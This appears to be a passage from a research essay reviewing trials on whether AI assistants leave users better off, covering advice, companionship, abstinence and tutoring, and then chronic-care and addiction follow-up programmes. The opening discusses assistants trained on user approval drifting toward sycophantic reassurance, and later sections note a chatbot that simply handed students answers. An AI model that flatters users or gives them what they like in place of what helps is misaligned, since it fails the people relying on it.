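These findings are consistent with Meta's because the models were trained differently. The three open models learned from preference pairs, whereas Meta and OpenAI added rewards fitted to live users' reactions, and Han and colleagues showed that the effect grows with the weight on that reward. Approval may also have influenced the open models before preference training. OpenAI says that its supervised examples include replies written by existing models. If developers of open models also use such replies,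 and the models that wrote them were trained on approval, the examples would contain those models' habits. Yang and colleagues did not test this, but it would mean that their comparison understates the influence of approval on the industry as a whole.

Outsiders cannot settle the question for the assistants most people use. OpenAI combines user feedback with other rewards, which since 2025 have included a score for sycophancy. Without knowing how much weight each reward gets, outsiders cannot tell which signal produced a given reply. An assistant might offer the worried user only reassurance because earlier users liked reassurance, because the examples it imitated offered nothing more, or because a safety rule discourages it from questioning a doctor's findings.

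To separate these causes, researchers would need to randomly assign users to versions of one assistant that differ only in how much weight training gave to approval, then track those users' progress. Meta built such versions and randomly assigned users to them, but it reported the number of hearts rather than users' progress.

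## Are people better off weeks after using an assistant?

Several teams have followed up with people days or weeks after they used an assistant. Their trials varied the topic, the assistant's manner or the amount of use, but not how the developer had trained the model. So the trials can show whether people ended up better off, but not whether training the model on approval was the reason.

### One conversation about a personal problem

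In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues recruited 2,302 adults representative of the UK population. Each participant chose a topic, either health, careers or relationships, and answered questions about that part of their life. The researchers randomly assigned most of them to discuss their topic with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, and a smaller group to talk to the same model about hobbies and interests. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later to report on their well-being and on what they had done with the advice.

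Of the people who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the assistant's advice. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said so. The assistant also made suggestions about hobbies to the hobby group, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed them.

The trial detected no lasting effect of the personal advice on well-being. The researchers combined ten questionnaires, covering mood, anxiety and depression among other things, into one score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group, adjusting for their starting scores. At the follow-up they scored 0.02 lower, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04, which is consistent with a small loss or a small gain. In both groups, people who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it. Those who act on suggestions may simply be readier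 to change something in their lives.

The trial included a hobby group because a friendly conversation can lift someone's mood whatever its subject. If the researchers had compared advice-seekers only with people who did nothing, they could not have told whether a gain came from the advice or from 20 minutes of pleasant conversation. Scores in both groups had returned to roughly their starting level by the follow-up, but because everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, it cannot show how either group would have fared without one.

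General well-being is also an imprecise measure of whether advice worked. Someone who took advice to look for another job might have sent four applications in three weeks but still be in the old job and feel much the same. The researchers did not measure progress on the problem itself, and they relied on people to report whether they had followed the advice.

In this trial, chats about hobbies left people in a better mood than chats about their problems, but the advantage had disappeared within three weeks. A developer who used the trial to train an assistant to maximise mood at the end of a chat would have taught it to steer people away from their problems and towards their hobbies.

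### Liking and wanting

Twenty minutes may be too little to change anyone's life. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to an assistant for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They varied how "relationship-seeking" the assistant was, meaning how much it joked, simulated emotion, claimed to have its own experiences and expressed personal interest in the user.

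To control this trait they used a steering vector. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers found a direction in these numbers, $v$, that corresponds to relationship-seeking replies, and added a multiple of it while the model was writing:

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here $h$ denotes the original activations and $\lambda$ the steering strength. When $\lambda=0$, the model (Llama 3.1 70B) behaves as usual. Positive values make it warmer and more personal, and negative values make it colder and more formal. Written instructions could produce similar behaviour, but they can't be adjusted as finely, and a user can get a model to ignore them.

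The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five strengths between −1 and +1. They also assigned people to discuss either emotional and personal matters or UK policy, and gave some assistants a memory of earlier conversations. In a second trial, run for comparison, another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the final questions a month later.

At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by about 0.17 points per session while ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19. Participants found the two kinds about equally helpful throughout.

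Attachment, by contrast, grew over the month. Each week participants reported how sad they felt when their conversations ended, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. It averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions of the assistant. It also rose by nearly 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking ones. Much of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Over the same month, participants felt less and less that the assistant understood them.

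Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a heavy smoker may crave cigarettes that no longer give much pleasure. The woman in Armstrong's case report, who kept asking ChatGPT for admission predictions although they upset her, may have been in a similar position.

Kirk and colleagues measured liking by ratings of how engaging and likeable the assistant was, and wanting by separation distress. They then sorted participants into four categories by how each measure had changed over the month. In 23% of participants, wanting grew while liking declined, a pattern the researchers describe as a signal of dependency. That figure alone is hard to interpret, because random variation in the ratings would have put some people in this category. The comparison between randomly assigned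 groups is more informative. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed the pattern. Among people who also discussed emotional matters, it was about one more for every 11.

After four weeks, the relationship-seeking versions had made no measurable difference to people's emotional or social health. If people had benefited, their growing attachment as the novelty faded would be no cause for concern, because the same pattern is normal in friendships. The researchers measured effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely people's scores vary. On a bell curve, a gain of 0.1 SD moves someone from the 50th percentile to the 54th. For emotional health, which covered depression, anxiety and general well-being, the estimate was 0.00 SD, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05. For social health, which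 covered loneliness and social connection, it was 0.04 SD, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10.

Talking about emotional matters for a month left people in slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than talking about policy. The emotional conversations may not have done harm, since that group ended the month in about the same emotional health as people who had only one conversation, while the policy group ended it in better emotional health. But the researchers did not randomly assign people between the one-month and single-conversation trials, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

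These results are relevant to when developers collect the feedback they use to train assistants. Kirk and colleagues point out that preferences collected in single conversations overstate how much people will go on liking a relationship-seeking assistant. Asking for ratings again after a month would correct some of that error, but measuring demand would not. After four weeks, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by nearly 6 points out of 100, though they were no healthier.

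The researchers asked volunteers to chat every weekday, often on topics they might not have chosen. People who seek out a companion at a bad time could respond differently. The researchers also took the final measurements as the daily conversations stopped, so the trial cannot show whether the attachment faded once people lost access.

### Five days of personalised advice

In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, giving the assistant access to participants' personal details raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. It also raised well-being at follow-up slightly compared with impersonal advice, but not above the level of the hobby group.

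*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested personalisation over repeated conversations. The 992 participants talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot had no information about them, another's received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third's received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

Personalisation changed little. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot as the days went by and rated it more competent and useful. Giving the chatbot personal information did not make people feel any closer to it or regret their decisions any less. People with a personalised chatbot were initially less willing to take its advice. The researchers suspect that differences in the chatbots' instructions explain this, because the chatbot with memory had no earlier conversations to draw on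 at that point.

Over the week, users of the impersonal chatbot and the one with memory became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. Users of the questionnaire-based chatbot did not become less comfortable asking friends or experts, and their lead over the impersonal group was statistically significant for experts, at about 0.3 SD. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot reciting a profile seems more like a machine and so is a less natural replacement for a human adviser, but they did not test this.

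The trial ended with the fifth session and did not measure well-being. It also had no group without a chatbot, so the decline in comfort might have come from spending a week thinking about difficult relationships. The trial still raises the possibility that an assistant's advice affects whom people turn to next.

### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, examined that possibility by taking assistants away. They recruited 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They randomly assigned about half to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 assistant websites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages.

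The people who abstained for two weeks became 0.10 SD less lonely than the comparison group. They met more people in person and reported more social support, and they did not spend measurably less time working. Some described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would otherwise have asked ChatGPT. Two weeks after the abstinence ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD. By then the abstainers also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, by 0.18 SD each, although neither difference had been significant when the abstinence ended. Emotional state and general well-being did not change detectably at either point.

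The study's main weakness is uneven dropout. By the end of the intervention, 26% of the comparison group had left, compared with 14% of the abstainers. Abstainers could earn $80 for complying, while the comparison group could earn less than $6. The results could mislead if the people who left were more or less lonely than those who stayed. Weighting the remaining participants to allow for dropout gave similar results, but this corrects only for differences the researchers had measured. Participants also knew which group they were in. Everyone had agreed in advance to give up AI in exchange for pay, and the people who depend on it most may have refused.

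The trial measured the effect of having an assistant available for everything, from shopping to work, so it does not show that any particular answer was bad. For example, a user may have got an excellent recipe from ChatGPT instead of phoning her mother for one.

An app that encourages such calls might have the opposite effect. Flourish is a well-being app whose chatbot, Sunnie, asks users how they feel and then recommends an activity, such as journaling or paying someone a compliment. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 students at three US colleges to receive the app or join a waiting list. After six weeks, students with the app reported more positive moods than those on the waiting list, by 0.33 SD. They also gained slightly more in resilience and sense of belonging, and their loneliness fell a little faster.

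This is the most favourable of the well-being trials, and it tested a product built to improve well-being. Students used the app for only about 5 to 20 minutes a week. The app did not detectably reduce depression, anxiety, stress or negative moods, perhaps because few of the students had clinical problems at the start. The waiting list is a weaker comparison than a hobby chat, because students who know they have received something meant to help may report feeling better for that reason. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third holds shares in it. Students still had the app when they took the last survey, so nobody knows whether the gains lasted after they stopped using it.

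People became less lonely by giving up AI in one trial and by using it in the other, possibly because Flourish directed students towards other people, whereas a general assistant can make asking other people unnecessary. Cachia and colleagues suspect that the app's real-world activities explain part of the social benefit, but they did not test a version without those activities.

Evidence over longer periods is much weaker. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service offering conversations with invented characters. Only 439 of them (37%) answered a second survey about a year later. Users who kept up AI companionship tended to have lower well-being and less contact with people. But the study did not randomly assign people to use companions more or less, so something else, such as the end of a friendship, could have caused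 both the lower well-being and the extra hours on Character.AI.

### What students can do without the assistant

Learning is easier to measure objectively than well-being, because a teacher can take the assistant away and set an exam to test what each student can do alone. The result does not depend on the student's mood or opinion of the assistant.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, students practised on problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with only their notes and textbook, or to have GPT Base or GPT Tutor as well. GPT Base was a plain chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT Tutor used the same model but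 had instructions to give hints and withhold the answer, along with correct solutions and a list of common mistakes supplied by teachers.

| | Notes and textbook only | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on practice problems | 28.4% | 42.1% | 64.5% |
| Score on the unaided exam | 32.1% | 26.7% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but had little effect on exam scores. Students who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor thought it had helped them do better in the exam. A developer who looked only at practice scores and students' opinions would have missed the exam results.

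The message students most often sent GPT Base was "What is the answer?", and the answer it gave was right only about half the time. Its mistakes do not appear to explain the lower exam scores. Bastani and colleagues compared results on each exam problem with results on the practice problem it closely resembled. Students did far worse in practice on problems where GPT Base tended to reason wrongly, but its faulty reasoning did not noticeably worsen their results on the matching exam problems. The researchers concluded that students had mainly used the chatbot as a crutch and done less of the thinking themselves.

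Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, but students can come to rely even more on a more accurate model. The more important limitation is that the exam followed the practice within the same session, so it measured what students had picked up that day, not what they remembered weeks later. The comparison between the two chatbots also does not isolate the effect of withholding answers, because GPT Tutor had the teachers' solutions and GPT Base did not.

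In two larger trials published in 2026, students used AI tools for eight weeks or a full term, and their test scores rose. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone. Half the classrooms used the Gemini assistant's Guided Learning feature in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Teachers planned these lessons, students worked in pairs sharing one device, and the class then discussed what it had learned. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2%.

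At the end of the trial, pupils in these classrooms scored 0.26 SD higher than the others, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The interval was wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. Pupils who were already strong gained more, and if that trend holds across the whole range, pupils about 1.3 SD below the average gained nothing. Google tested its own product, although an outside organisation designed and ran the tests. The trial compared ordinary teaching with a package that combined Gemini with tablets or computers, pair work and newly planned lessons, so Gemini may not account for all of the gain.

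GPT Tutor also gave hints instead of answers, yet it left exam scores in Turkey unchanged. The difference may partly be because the pupils in Sierra Leone had far more practice. They averaged about 15 hours with Gemini, while the students in Turkey used their tutor for only part of four 90-minute sessions. Qualified teachers are also scarce in Sierra Leone, especially in rural areas, so Gemini may have given pupils help they could not easily get elsewhere.

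Who decides how students use the tutor may also matter. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 7,200 students in applied science and mathematics courses, where instructors designed AI tools for their own classes. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start using the tools immediately or a term later. Many instructors built coaches that asked questions, and most required students to attempt a problem before seeing the answer. Scores on exams without AI rose by 0.26 SD when the researchers compared classes and by 0.32 SD when they compared students.

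Students' satisfaction with their courses did not change detectably, though the estimates were slightly negative. A university that judged the tools by course evaluations would have found no reason to keep them. Li and colleagues think their results were better than those of earlier trials, including the one in Turkey, because instructors know their own students. That cannot be the whole explanation, because pupils in Sierra Leone gained from a tool that Google designed centrally, although teachers planned the lessons around it. The trial was also too small to show which of the many tools helped, and the learning results come from only 44 classes during the experiment, each observed for one term.

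In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) had more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee practise mathematics on a computer, with or without an AI tutor. Some students had to get three answers in a row right before moving on. On a test one week later, the results were most encouraging for students who had both the tutor and this requirement, but even their gains were only marginally statistically significant. The delay makes this a better test of lasting learning than an exam in the same session, and the results suggest that the benefit of a tutor can be small even in a carefully structured exercise.

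### What an average near zero leaves open

The trials suggest that how much people like an assistant, or how well they do while using it, does not reliably predict how they fare later. GPT Base raised students' practice scores but lowered their exam scores, while the instructors' tools raised exam scores without making students more satisfied. Weeks of ordinary conversation with a general assistant have produced little measurable change in well-being. There is no sign of serious harm to the average user, and little sign of lasting benefit except from products and lessons designed to produce it.

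The averages near zero don't show that assistants neglect their users or that they are harmless, because large effects on a few people may barely change an average. Suppose one participant in 20 has a recurring fear like that of the user with the headaches, and a month with the assistant improves that person's emotional health by 0.5 SD, a substantial benefit. If nobody else is affected, the average rises by only 0.025 SD. If the assistant instead makes those people worse by the same amount, the average falls by 0.025 SD. Both figures are well within the range of −0.05 to 0.05 that Kirk and colleagues reported for relationship-seeking assistants.

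By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 25,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.025 SD. If it included only people with the recurring fear, it would need about 63 in each group. Smaller trials of people who share a particular problem could therefore answer questions that general surveys cannot.

Individual cases cannot replace such trials. Luettgau and colleagues also found that about 6–8% of participants crossed the usual threshold for depression or anxiety between the conversation and the follow-up. The rate was much the same among people who had discussed a personal problem and people who had talked about their hobbies, but someone who interviewed only the first group could easily have blamed the chatbot.

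Neglect is harder still to establish, because it means the assistant could have done more for the user and did not. A person may be no happier three weeks after a conversation about a failing marriage because the assistant offered only comfort, or because no conversation could have repaired the marriage in that time. To tell these apart, a trial has to include an assistant that does better. The experiment in Turkey included one, GPT Tutor. It ran on the same model as GPT Base, but students who used it scored 5 percentage points higher in the exam than those who used GPT Base. The model could therefore have served GPT Base's users better with different instructions and some help from their teachers.

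For personal problems, Luettgau and colleagues came closest to such a comparison. They gave some versions of GPT-4o instructions based on goal-setting and cognitive behavioural therapy, and told some to make their advice more actionable. Neither change improved well-being at the follow-up. But each person had only one conversation, so no version could ask a week later whether the advice had worked, or suggest something else if it had not.

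## What have chronic-care and addiction services learned about follow-up?

Health services have long experience with asking later whether the help worked and trying something else if it did not, two steps missing from those single conversations. They developed this follow-up for conditions that one appointment rarely resolves, such as depression, diabetes and addiction. Some programmes helped patients a good deal, others made no difference, and at least one did worse than ordinary treatment.

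### When nobody checks between visits

A doctor's appointment, like a conversation with an assistant, usually starts when someone brings a problem. The doctor examines the patient, gives advice or a prescription, and the appointment ends. This works for an ear infection, but the outcome of treating high blood pressure depends on what the patient does for years afterwards. The doctor may hear about that only if the patient books another appointment.

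Patients often do less than their doctors recommend. *Drug Dependence, a Chronic Medical Illness* (McLellan, Lewis and colleagues, 2000) reviewed two decades of research and reported that fewer than 40% of patients with hypertension or asthma took their medicine fully as prescribed, and fewer than 30% kept to recommended changes in diet or behaviour. Each year, 50% to 70% of adults with these conditions had symptoms return badly enough to need more medical care.

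In the 1990s the American physician Edward Wagner and colleagues drew up the Chronic Care Model, a plan for reorganising clinics around patients with chronic illness. *An Overview of Chronic Disease Models* describes it as a guide for moving from acute, episodic care to care in which the clinic takes the initiative. The model has six parts, which *Perceived facilitators and barriers in diabetes care* and *The primary health care in the emirate of Abu Dhabi* explain in practical terms.

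| Part of the model | What it means in practice |
|---|---|
| Self-management support | Staff help patients set goals, make plans and solve problems, then follow up |
| Delivery system design | A team plans the care of each condition and divides up the work |
| Decision support | Treatment guidelines are part of daily practice |
| Clinical information systems | A database tracks each patient and alerts staff to tests that are due |
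| Community resources | The clinic links patients to local help, such as exercise programmes |
| Organisation of health care | Leaders back the changes, and incentives reward quality |

An assistant that gives the worried user accurate facts about headaches every Sunday provides something like decision support, but little else on this list. Even if it remembers earlier chats, it may have no procedure for noticing that she has asked the same question for nine weeks, or for doing anything differently in the tenth.

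### A care manager for depression

One of the best-known tests of this approach is IMPACT, a trial of "collaborative care" for depression in older people. Unützer and colleagues (2002), in *Collaborative care management of late-life depression in the primary care setting*, recruited 1,801 patients aged 60 or over from 18 clinics in five US states and randomly assigned about half to usual care. The rest could work for up to a year with a care manager, who treated them under the supervision of a psychiatrist and their own doctor.

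Treatment began with either medication or problem-solving treatment, a short talking therapy that the care manager delivered. If a patient did not respond, the team switched or combined these treatments, according to *Current state of research on psychotherapy for home-living vulnerable older adults*. If the depression still persisted, the team could add further psychotherapy or arrange a hospital stay. The programme also prepared patients for a relapse with a prevention plan, which MDedge, a medical news site, reports listed warning signs, steps the patient could take and what to do if symptoms came back.

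*Impact of Collaborative Care on Depression in Patients Aged 60+* describes a later German version, with telephone sessions every two weeks and an evaluation every eight weeks. At each evaluation, the team decided whether to reduce the calls to every four weeks, keep them at every two weeks, or increase contact by moving the patient to weekly problem-solving training.

In the American trial, symptoms had dropped by at least half after twelve months in 45% of patients with a care manager and 19% of those in usual care. The average difference in severity was 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Patients with a care manager also reported less difficulty with daily life, by 0.9 points out of 10, and a better quality of life, by 0.6 points out of 10. The programme cost an average of $553 per patient for the year, according to a 2002 summary by CHCS, a US health-policy organisation.

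These are large benefits for a common condition, but the care managers delivered more treatment as well as more contact. *Effect of collaborative depression treatment on risk for diabetes*, which followed 119 of the patients for nine years, reports that 60% of those in the programme received psychotherapy during the trial, compared with 17% in usual care. Some of the benefit may have come from care managers getting patients into therapy they would otherwise have gone without.

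Schillok, Gensichen and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Components of Collaborative Care for Depression in Primary Care*, combined individual patients' records from many trials to see which parts of collaborative care were associated with the biggest improvements. They concluded that clinics might prioritize the treatment itself, such as psychotherapy that follows a manual, or family involvement. In a dissertation on the same analysis, Schillok (2025) also recommends regular symptom monitoring and immediate access to emergency support. The trials mostly tested whole packages of care, so these associations do not prove what each part contributes.

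IMPACT also did better than most programmes of its kind. *Integrated approaches to geriatric mental disorders* gives a pooled odds ratio of 1.78 for responding to treatment. If 19% of patients respond under usual care, as in IMPACT, that ratio implies about 29% under collaborative care, compared with 45% in IMPACT. The Mental Elf, a website that summarises mental-health research, reports that clinics rarely offer collaborative care routinely, because they lack resources and are unsure which components matter.

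### Intensive follow-up in Camden

A programme in Camden, New Jersey, offered even more contact to patients with more complicated problems. It looked for people with repeated hospital stays, several chronic conditions and difficulties such as homelessness or drug use. After these patients left hospital, nurses, social workers and community health workers visited them, went with them to doctors' appointments, and helped them manage their medicines and apply for benefits. The approach, which became known as "hotspotting", spread to other cities with federal funding before anyone had tested it in a randomised trial.

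*Health Care Hotspotting* (Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of that trial, which had 800 patients. Patients in the programme received an average of 7.6 home visits and 8.8 phone calls, and 95% had at least three contacts with the team. Yet 62.3% of them were back in hospital within 180 days, compared with 61.7% of patients who received usual care. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a reduction of 6 percentage points to an increase of nearly 8.

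Without a control group, the programme would have appeared to reduce hospital admissions. Patients qualified only if they had been admitted at least once in the six months before the hospital stay during which they enrolled, so the share with an admission fell 38 percentage points, from 100% before the programme to 62% after it. The control group's rate fell just as much. Comparing with an earlier period would have made the programme appear harmful, because patients were 29 percentage points more likely to be admitted after it than 12 to 18 months before it.

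Finkelstein and colleagues attribute the misleading improvement to regression to the mean. People whom a programme selects at an extreme moment will tend to be closer to their usual state when someone measures them again. If two measurements have the same average $\mu$ and the same spread, are related in a straight line and have correlation $\rho$, then a person who scores $x$ on the first occasion has an expected second score of

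$$\mathbb{E}[X_2 \mid X_1=x] = \mu+\rho\,(x-\mu)$$

Suppose users' moods average 6 out of 10, and the correlation between moods a week apart is 0.4. Someone who writes to an assistant when her mood is 2 has an expected mood of $6+0.4(2-6)=4.4$ a week later. That is a gain of 2.4 points even if the conversation has no effect.

People often seek help when they feel worst, so a developer who surveyed distressed users a week later would probably see an improvement whatever the assistant had told them. The soothing and probing replies to the worried user could both appear to work, and only randomly assigning users to one or the other would show which had helped. *Hotspotters Project*, the plan for a newer Dutch trial, includes two to eight months of observation before patients begin their programme, to try to address the same problem.

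It is less clear why the visits in Camden achieved so little. The programme mostly connected people to existing services, which may have been inadequate. Staff aimed to visit patients within five days of their return home and get them to a doctor within seven, but met both goals for only 28% of patients. Some patients had no stable home or phone, and doctors had few free appointments. In other trials, support after a hospital stay reduced readmissions by 15–45% among patients covered by Medicare, the US programme mainly for older people, but those patients had generally used hospitals much less beforehand than the patients in Camden.

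The average may also hide a benefit for some patients. Yang, Wiest and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial* (2023) and found fewer readmissions at 30 and 90 days among patients who participated more. Some of the researchers worked for the organisation that ran the programme. Their result is a reason to test the programme again on patients likely to take part, but it is weaker evidence than the original comparison because the trial did not assign participation at random.

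### Judging addiction treatment after it stops

McLellan and colleagues argued that addiction services had problems with measurement as well as care. Between 40% and 60% of patients treated for dependence on alcohol or other drugs returned to active use within a year of discharge. Patients with hypertension or asthma relapse at similar or higher rates, and people don't generally conclude from this that blood-pressure tablets are useless. Yet many doctors took the relapse rates in addiction as evidence that treatment did not work.

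One thought experiment treats hypertension the way many clinics treated addiction. Patients would spend 28 days in a residential programme, attend counselling about diet and exercise, and go home, usually without medicine or further checks. Six to twelve months later, evaluators would count as successes only the people whose blood pressure had stayed normal throughout, and most patients would fail. Doctors see a return of high blood pressure after someone stops taking tablets as a sign that the tablets were working, but evaluators of addiction treatment took relapse after treatment ended as a sign that it had failed.

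A later trial shows how much the timing of a measurement can matter. Weiss and colleagues (2011), in *Adjunctive counseling during brief and extended buprenorphine-naloxone treatment for prescription opioid dependence*, treated 653 people with buprenorphine, a medicine that only partly activates the receptors other opioids act on. In the first phase, patients took the medication for two weeks, gradually came off it over the next two and were then observed for eight. Success meant little or no opioid use, based on patients' reports and urine tests. Patients who did not succeed could enter a second phase, with twelve weeks of medication before the withdrawal.

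| Point of measurement | Patients who succeeded |
|---|---|
| After the brief treatment and eight weeks of observation | 43 of 653 (6.6%) |
| At the end of the twelve weeks of medication | 177 of 360 (49.2%) |
| Eight weeks after withdrawal from that medication | 31 of 360 (8.6%) |

An evaluation in week 12 of the second phase would have shown about half the patients doing well, but by week 24 fewer than one in ten were. Weiss and colleagues also randomly assigned some patients to addiction counselling on top of regular medical visits, but the counselling made no difference at any of the three points.

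No comparison group in the trial stayed on buprenorphine after week 12, so the trial cannot show how many of the 177 would have continued to do well if they had stayed on it. Still, a fall this steep suggests that the medicine had been controlling the problem without curing it. *Impact of Continuing Care on Recovery From Substance Use Disorder* (McKay, 2021), a review by a psychologist who has run many of the field's trials, concludes that longer periods on medication for opioid dependence produce better outcomes than shorter ones.

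This makes it harder to judge an assistant by whether its users eventually stop needing it. Some help works only while it continues, and a person who returns every week for such help may be using it well. Good and bad reliance differ in what happens to the problem between visits. Patients on buprenorphine used fewer opioids as they kept coming back, while the worried user keeps coming back and her worry returns as often as before.

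Not everyone accepts the comparison with chronic illness. *Is alcohol dependence best viewed as a chronic relapsing disorder?* argues that most people with alcohol dependence do not behave as though they have such a disorder. *Addiction and the Brain-Disease Fallacy* cites two large US population surveys in which 77% and 86% of people who had once been addicted reported no problems in the previous year. Clinics see an unrepresentative group because people who recover without help never come in and people who relapse return repeatedly.

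Both sides can be right, because McLellan and colleagues were writing about patients in treatment, while the surveys covered everyone who had ever been addicted. But the surveys are a reason not to put every heavy drinker on a five-year schedule of checks. Developers of assistants, like clinics, hear mostly from the people who keep returning.

Addiction services have been slow to adopt the chronic-illness approach even for the patients who need it. About 22 years after McLellan and colleagues argued for it, *Treating equivalent cases differently* compared Norway's treatment guidelines for addiction and type 2 diabetes. Both recommended long-term care, but the diabetes guideline was much more explicit about how often to see the patient and what to measure.

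### Checkups, calls and a phone app

Addiction specialists call planned contact after the main phase of treatment "continuing care". McKay reports a 2014 meta-analysis by Blodgett and colleagues of 19 randomised trials that compared continuing care with little or none. On average, continuing care improved outcomes by 0.19 standard deviations at the end of the programme and by 0.27 at a later follow-up.

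That average covers very different results. In an earlier review, about half the interventions had positive effects. The successful ones tended to last at least a year and to make more effort to keep patients involved. They also tended to be compared with weaker treatments, which would make any programme look better. *Treating Alcoholism As a Chronic Disease* describes one of the successes. Men who had entered alcohol treatment for the first time received either visits from a nurse over twelve months or a review appointment every six weeks. Researchers followed them for five years, and the men visited by nurses had higher rates of abstinence and fewer blackouts.

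The clearest procedure for handling relapse is the recovery management checkup, which Michael Dennis and Christy Scott developed in Illinois. Every three months, staff interview the patient with a standard questionnaire and test a urine sample. If the results suggest a need for treatment, the patient goes straight to a "linkage manager", who discusses the return to drug use, asks what is getting in the way of treatment, books a place and arranges transport.

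McKay describes three trials of checkups. In a two-year trial with 448 adults, patients who had checkups needed treatment at fewer of the quarterly assessments, but they did not have significantly more days of abstinence. In a four-year trial with 446 adults, patients who had checkups were abstinent for significantly more days (1,026 compared with 932, or about 70% of the period compared with 64%) and had fewer problems related to drugs or alcohol. A three-year trial followed 480 women who had come from jail or prison. Among those not on probation, 47% of the women with checkups used alcohol or drugs weekly, compared with 60% of the others. Women on probation did not benefit, possibly because the authorities were already monitoring them closely.

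The four-year trial is especially useful because both groups had the same quarterly assessments, but staff acted on the results for only half of the patients. The extra 94 days of abstinence therefore came from what followed the assessments. Checkups cost $2,184 more per patient than assessments alone, or about $23 for each additional day of abstinence.

Research interviews may themselves help patients, which would make this comparison a conservative one. In one study that randomly assigned patients to different interview schedules, those with short, infrequent interviews went on to drink more than those with longer, more frequent ones. Being asked about drinking perhaps makes people pay more attention to it. Other studies of whether such interviews affect drinking have had mixed results.

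More recent work supports the checkups, with qualifications. *Recovery support services as part of the continuum of care* calls their benefit "modest, but reliable". *Recent Incarceration and Minoritized Racial Status as Barriers* (Kahn, Hart and colleagues, 2024) analysed a 266-patient trial of checkups in ordinary medical clinics. The checkups worked better than the comparison treatment, especially early in the year, but they did less for people who had recently spent more time in jail and for patients from racial minorities. Linkage managers can arrange a place in treatment but can't make someone stay, and *Impact of social determinants on opioid use disorder treatment engagement after release* acknowledges that many participants still struggle to enter treatment or continue it.

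McKay and colleagues developed a cheaper form of contact, in which a counsellor phones the patient, asks about recent drug use and risks, and offers advice. These calls have fairly consistently improved outcomes for people with alcohol problems. A twelve-week version, tested on a wider group of patients, produced an abstinence rate of 57%, compared with 47% for group counselling, and cost about $300 less per patient. The calls have helped people with cocaine problems less consistently. A two-year programme of up to 39 calls had no overall effect on them, but it did help those who were still using cocaine or drinking in their first weeks of treatment.

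In the same trial, one group of patients received a $10 gift coupon for every session they completed in the first year. Attendance almost doubled, but these patients did slightly worse on drug and alcohol use than patients who received the calls without coupons. In other trials, rewarding patients for abstinence did reduce their drug use. A manager who judged the calls by attendance would have considered the coupons a success, and a company can make the same mistake by taking frequent return visits as proof that its assistant helps.

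In their next trial, McKay and colleagues started the calls at the beginning of intensive treatment, pursued patients more vigorously when they stopped answering, and pushed them more actively towards local recovery services. After twelve months, these patients were doing worse than those who had received only the intensive treatment. The researchers suspect that two demanding programmes at once had overburdened or confused people.

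The phone app A-CHESS, which David Gustafson and colleagues tested in a trial published in 2014, is closer to an AI assistant. Patients learn to use it before they leave residential treatment for alcohol problems. *Mobile Delivery of Treatment for Alcohol Use Disorders* explains that a counsellor enters each patient's goals, care plan and triggers for drinking. According to *Couple-Focused Smartphone Intervention to Reduce Problem Drinking*, the app prompts a weekly check-in and can warn patients when they approach places they have marked as risky, such as a bar where they used to drink. It also connects patients to other people in recovery and can email treatment staff when a patient reports something worrying.

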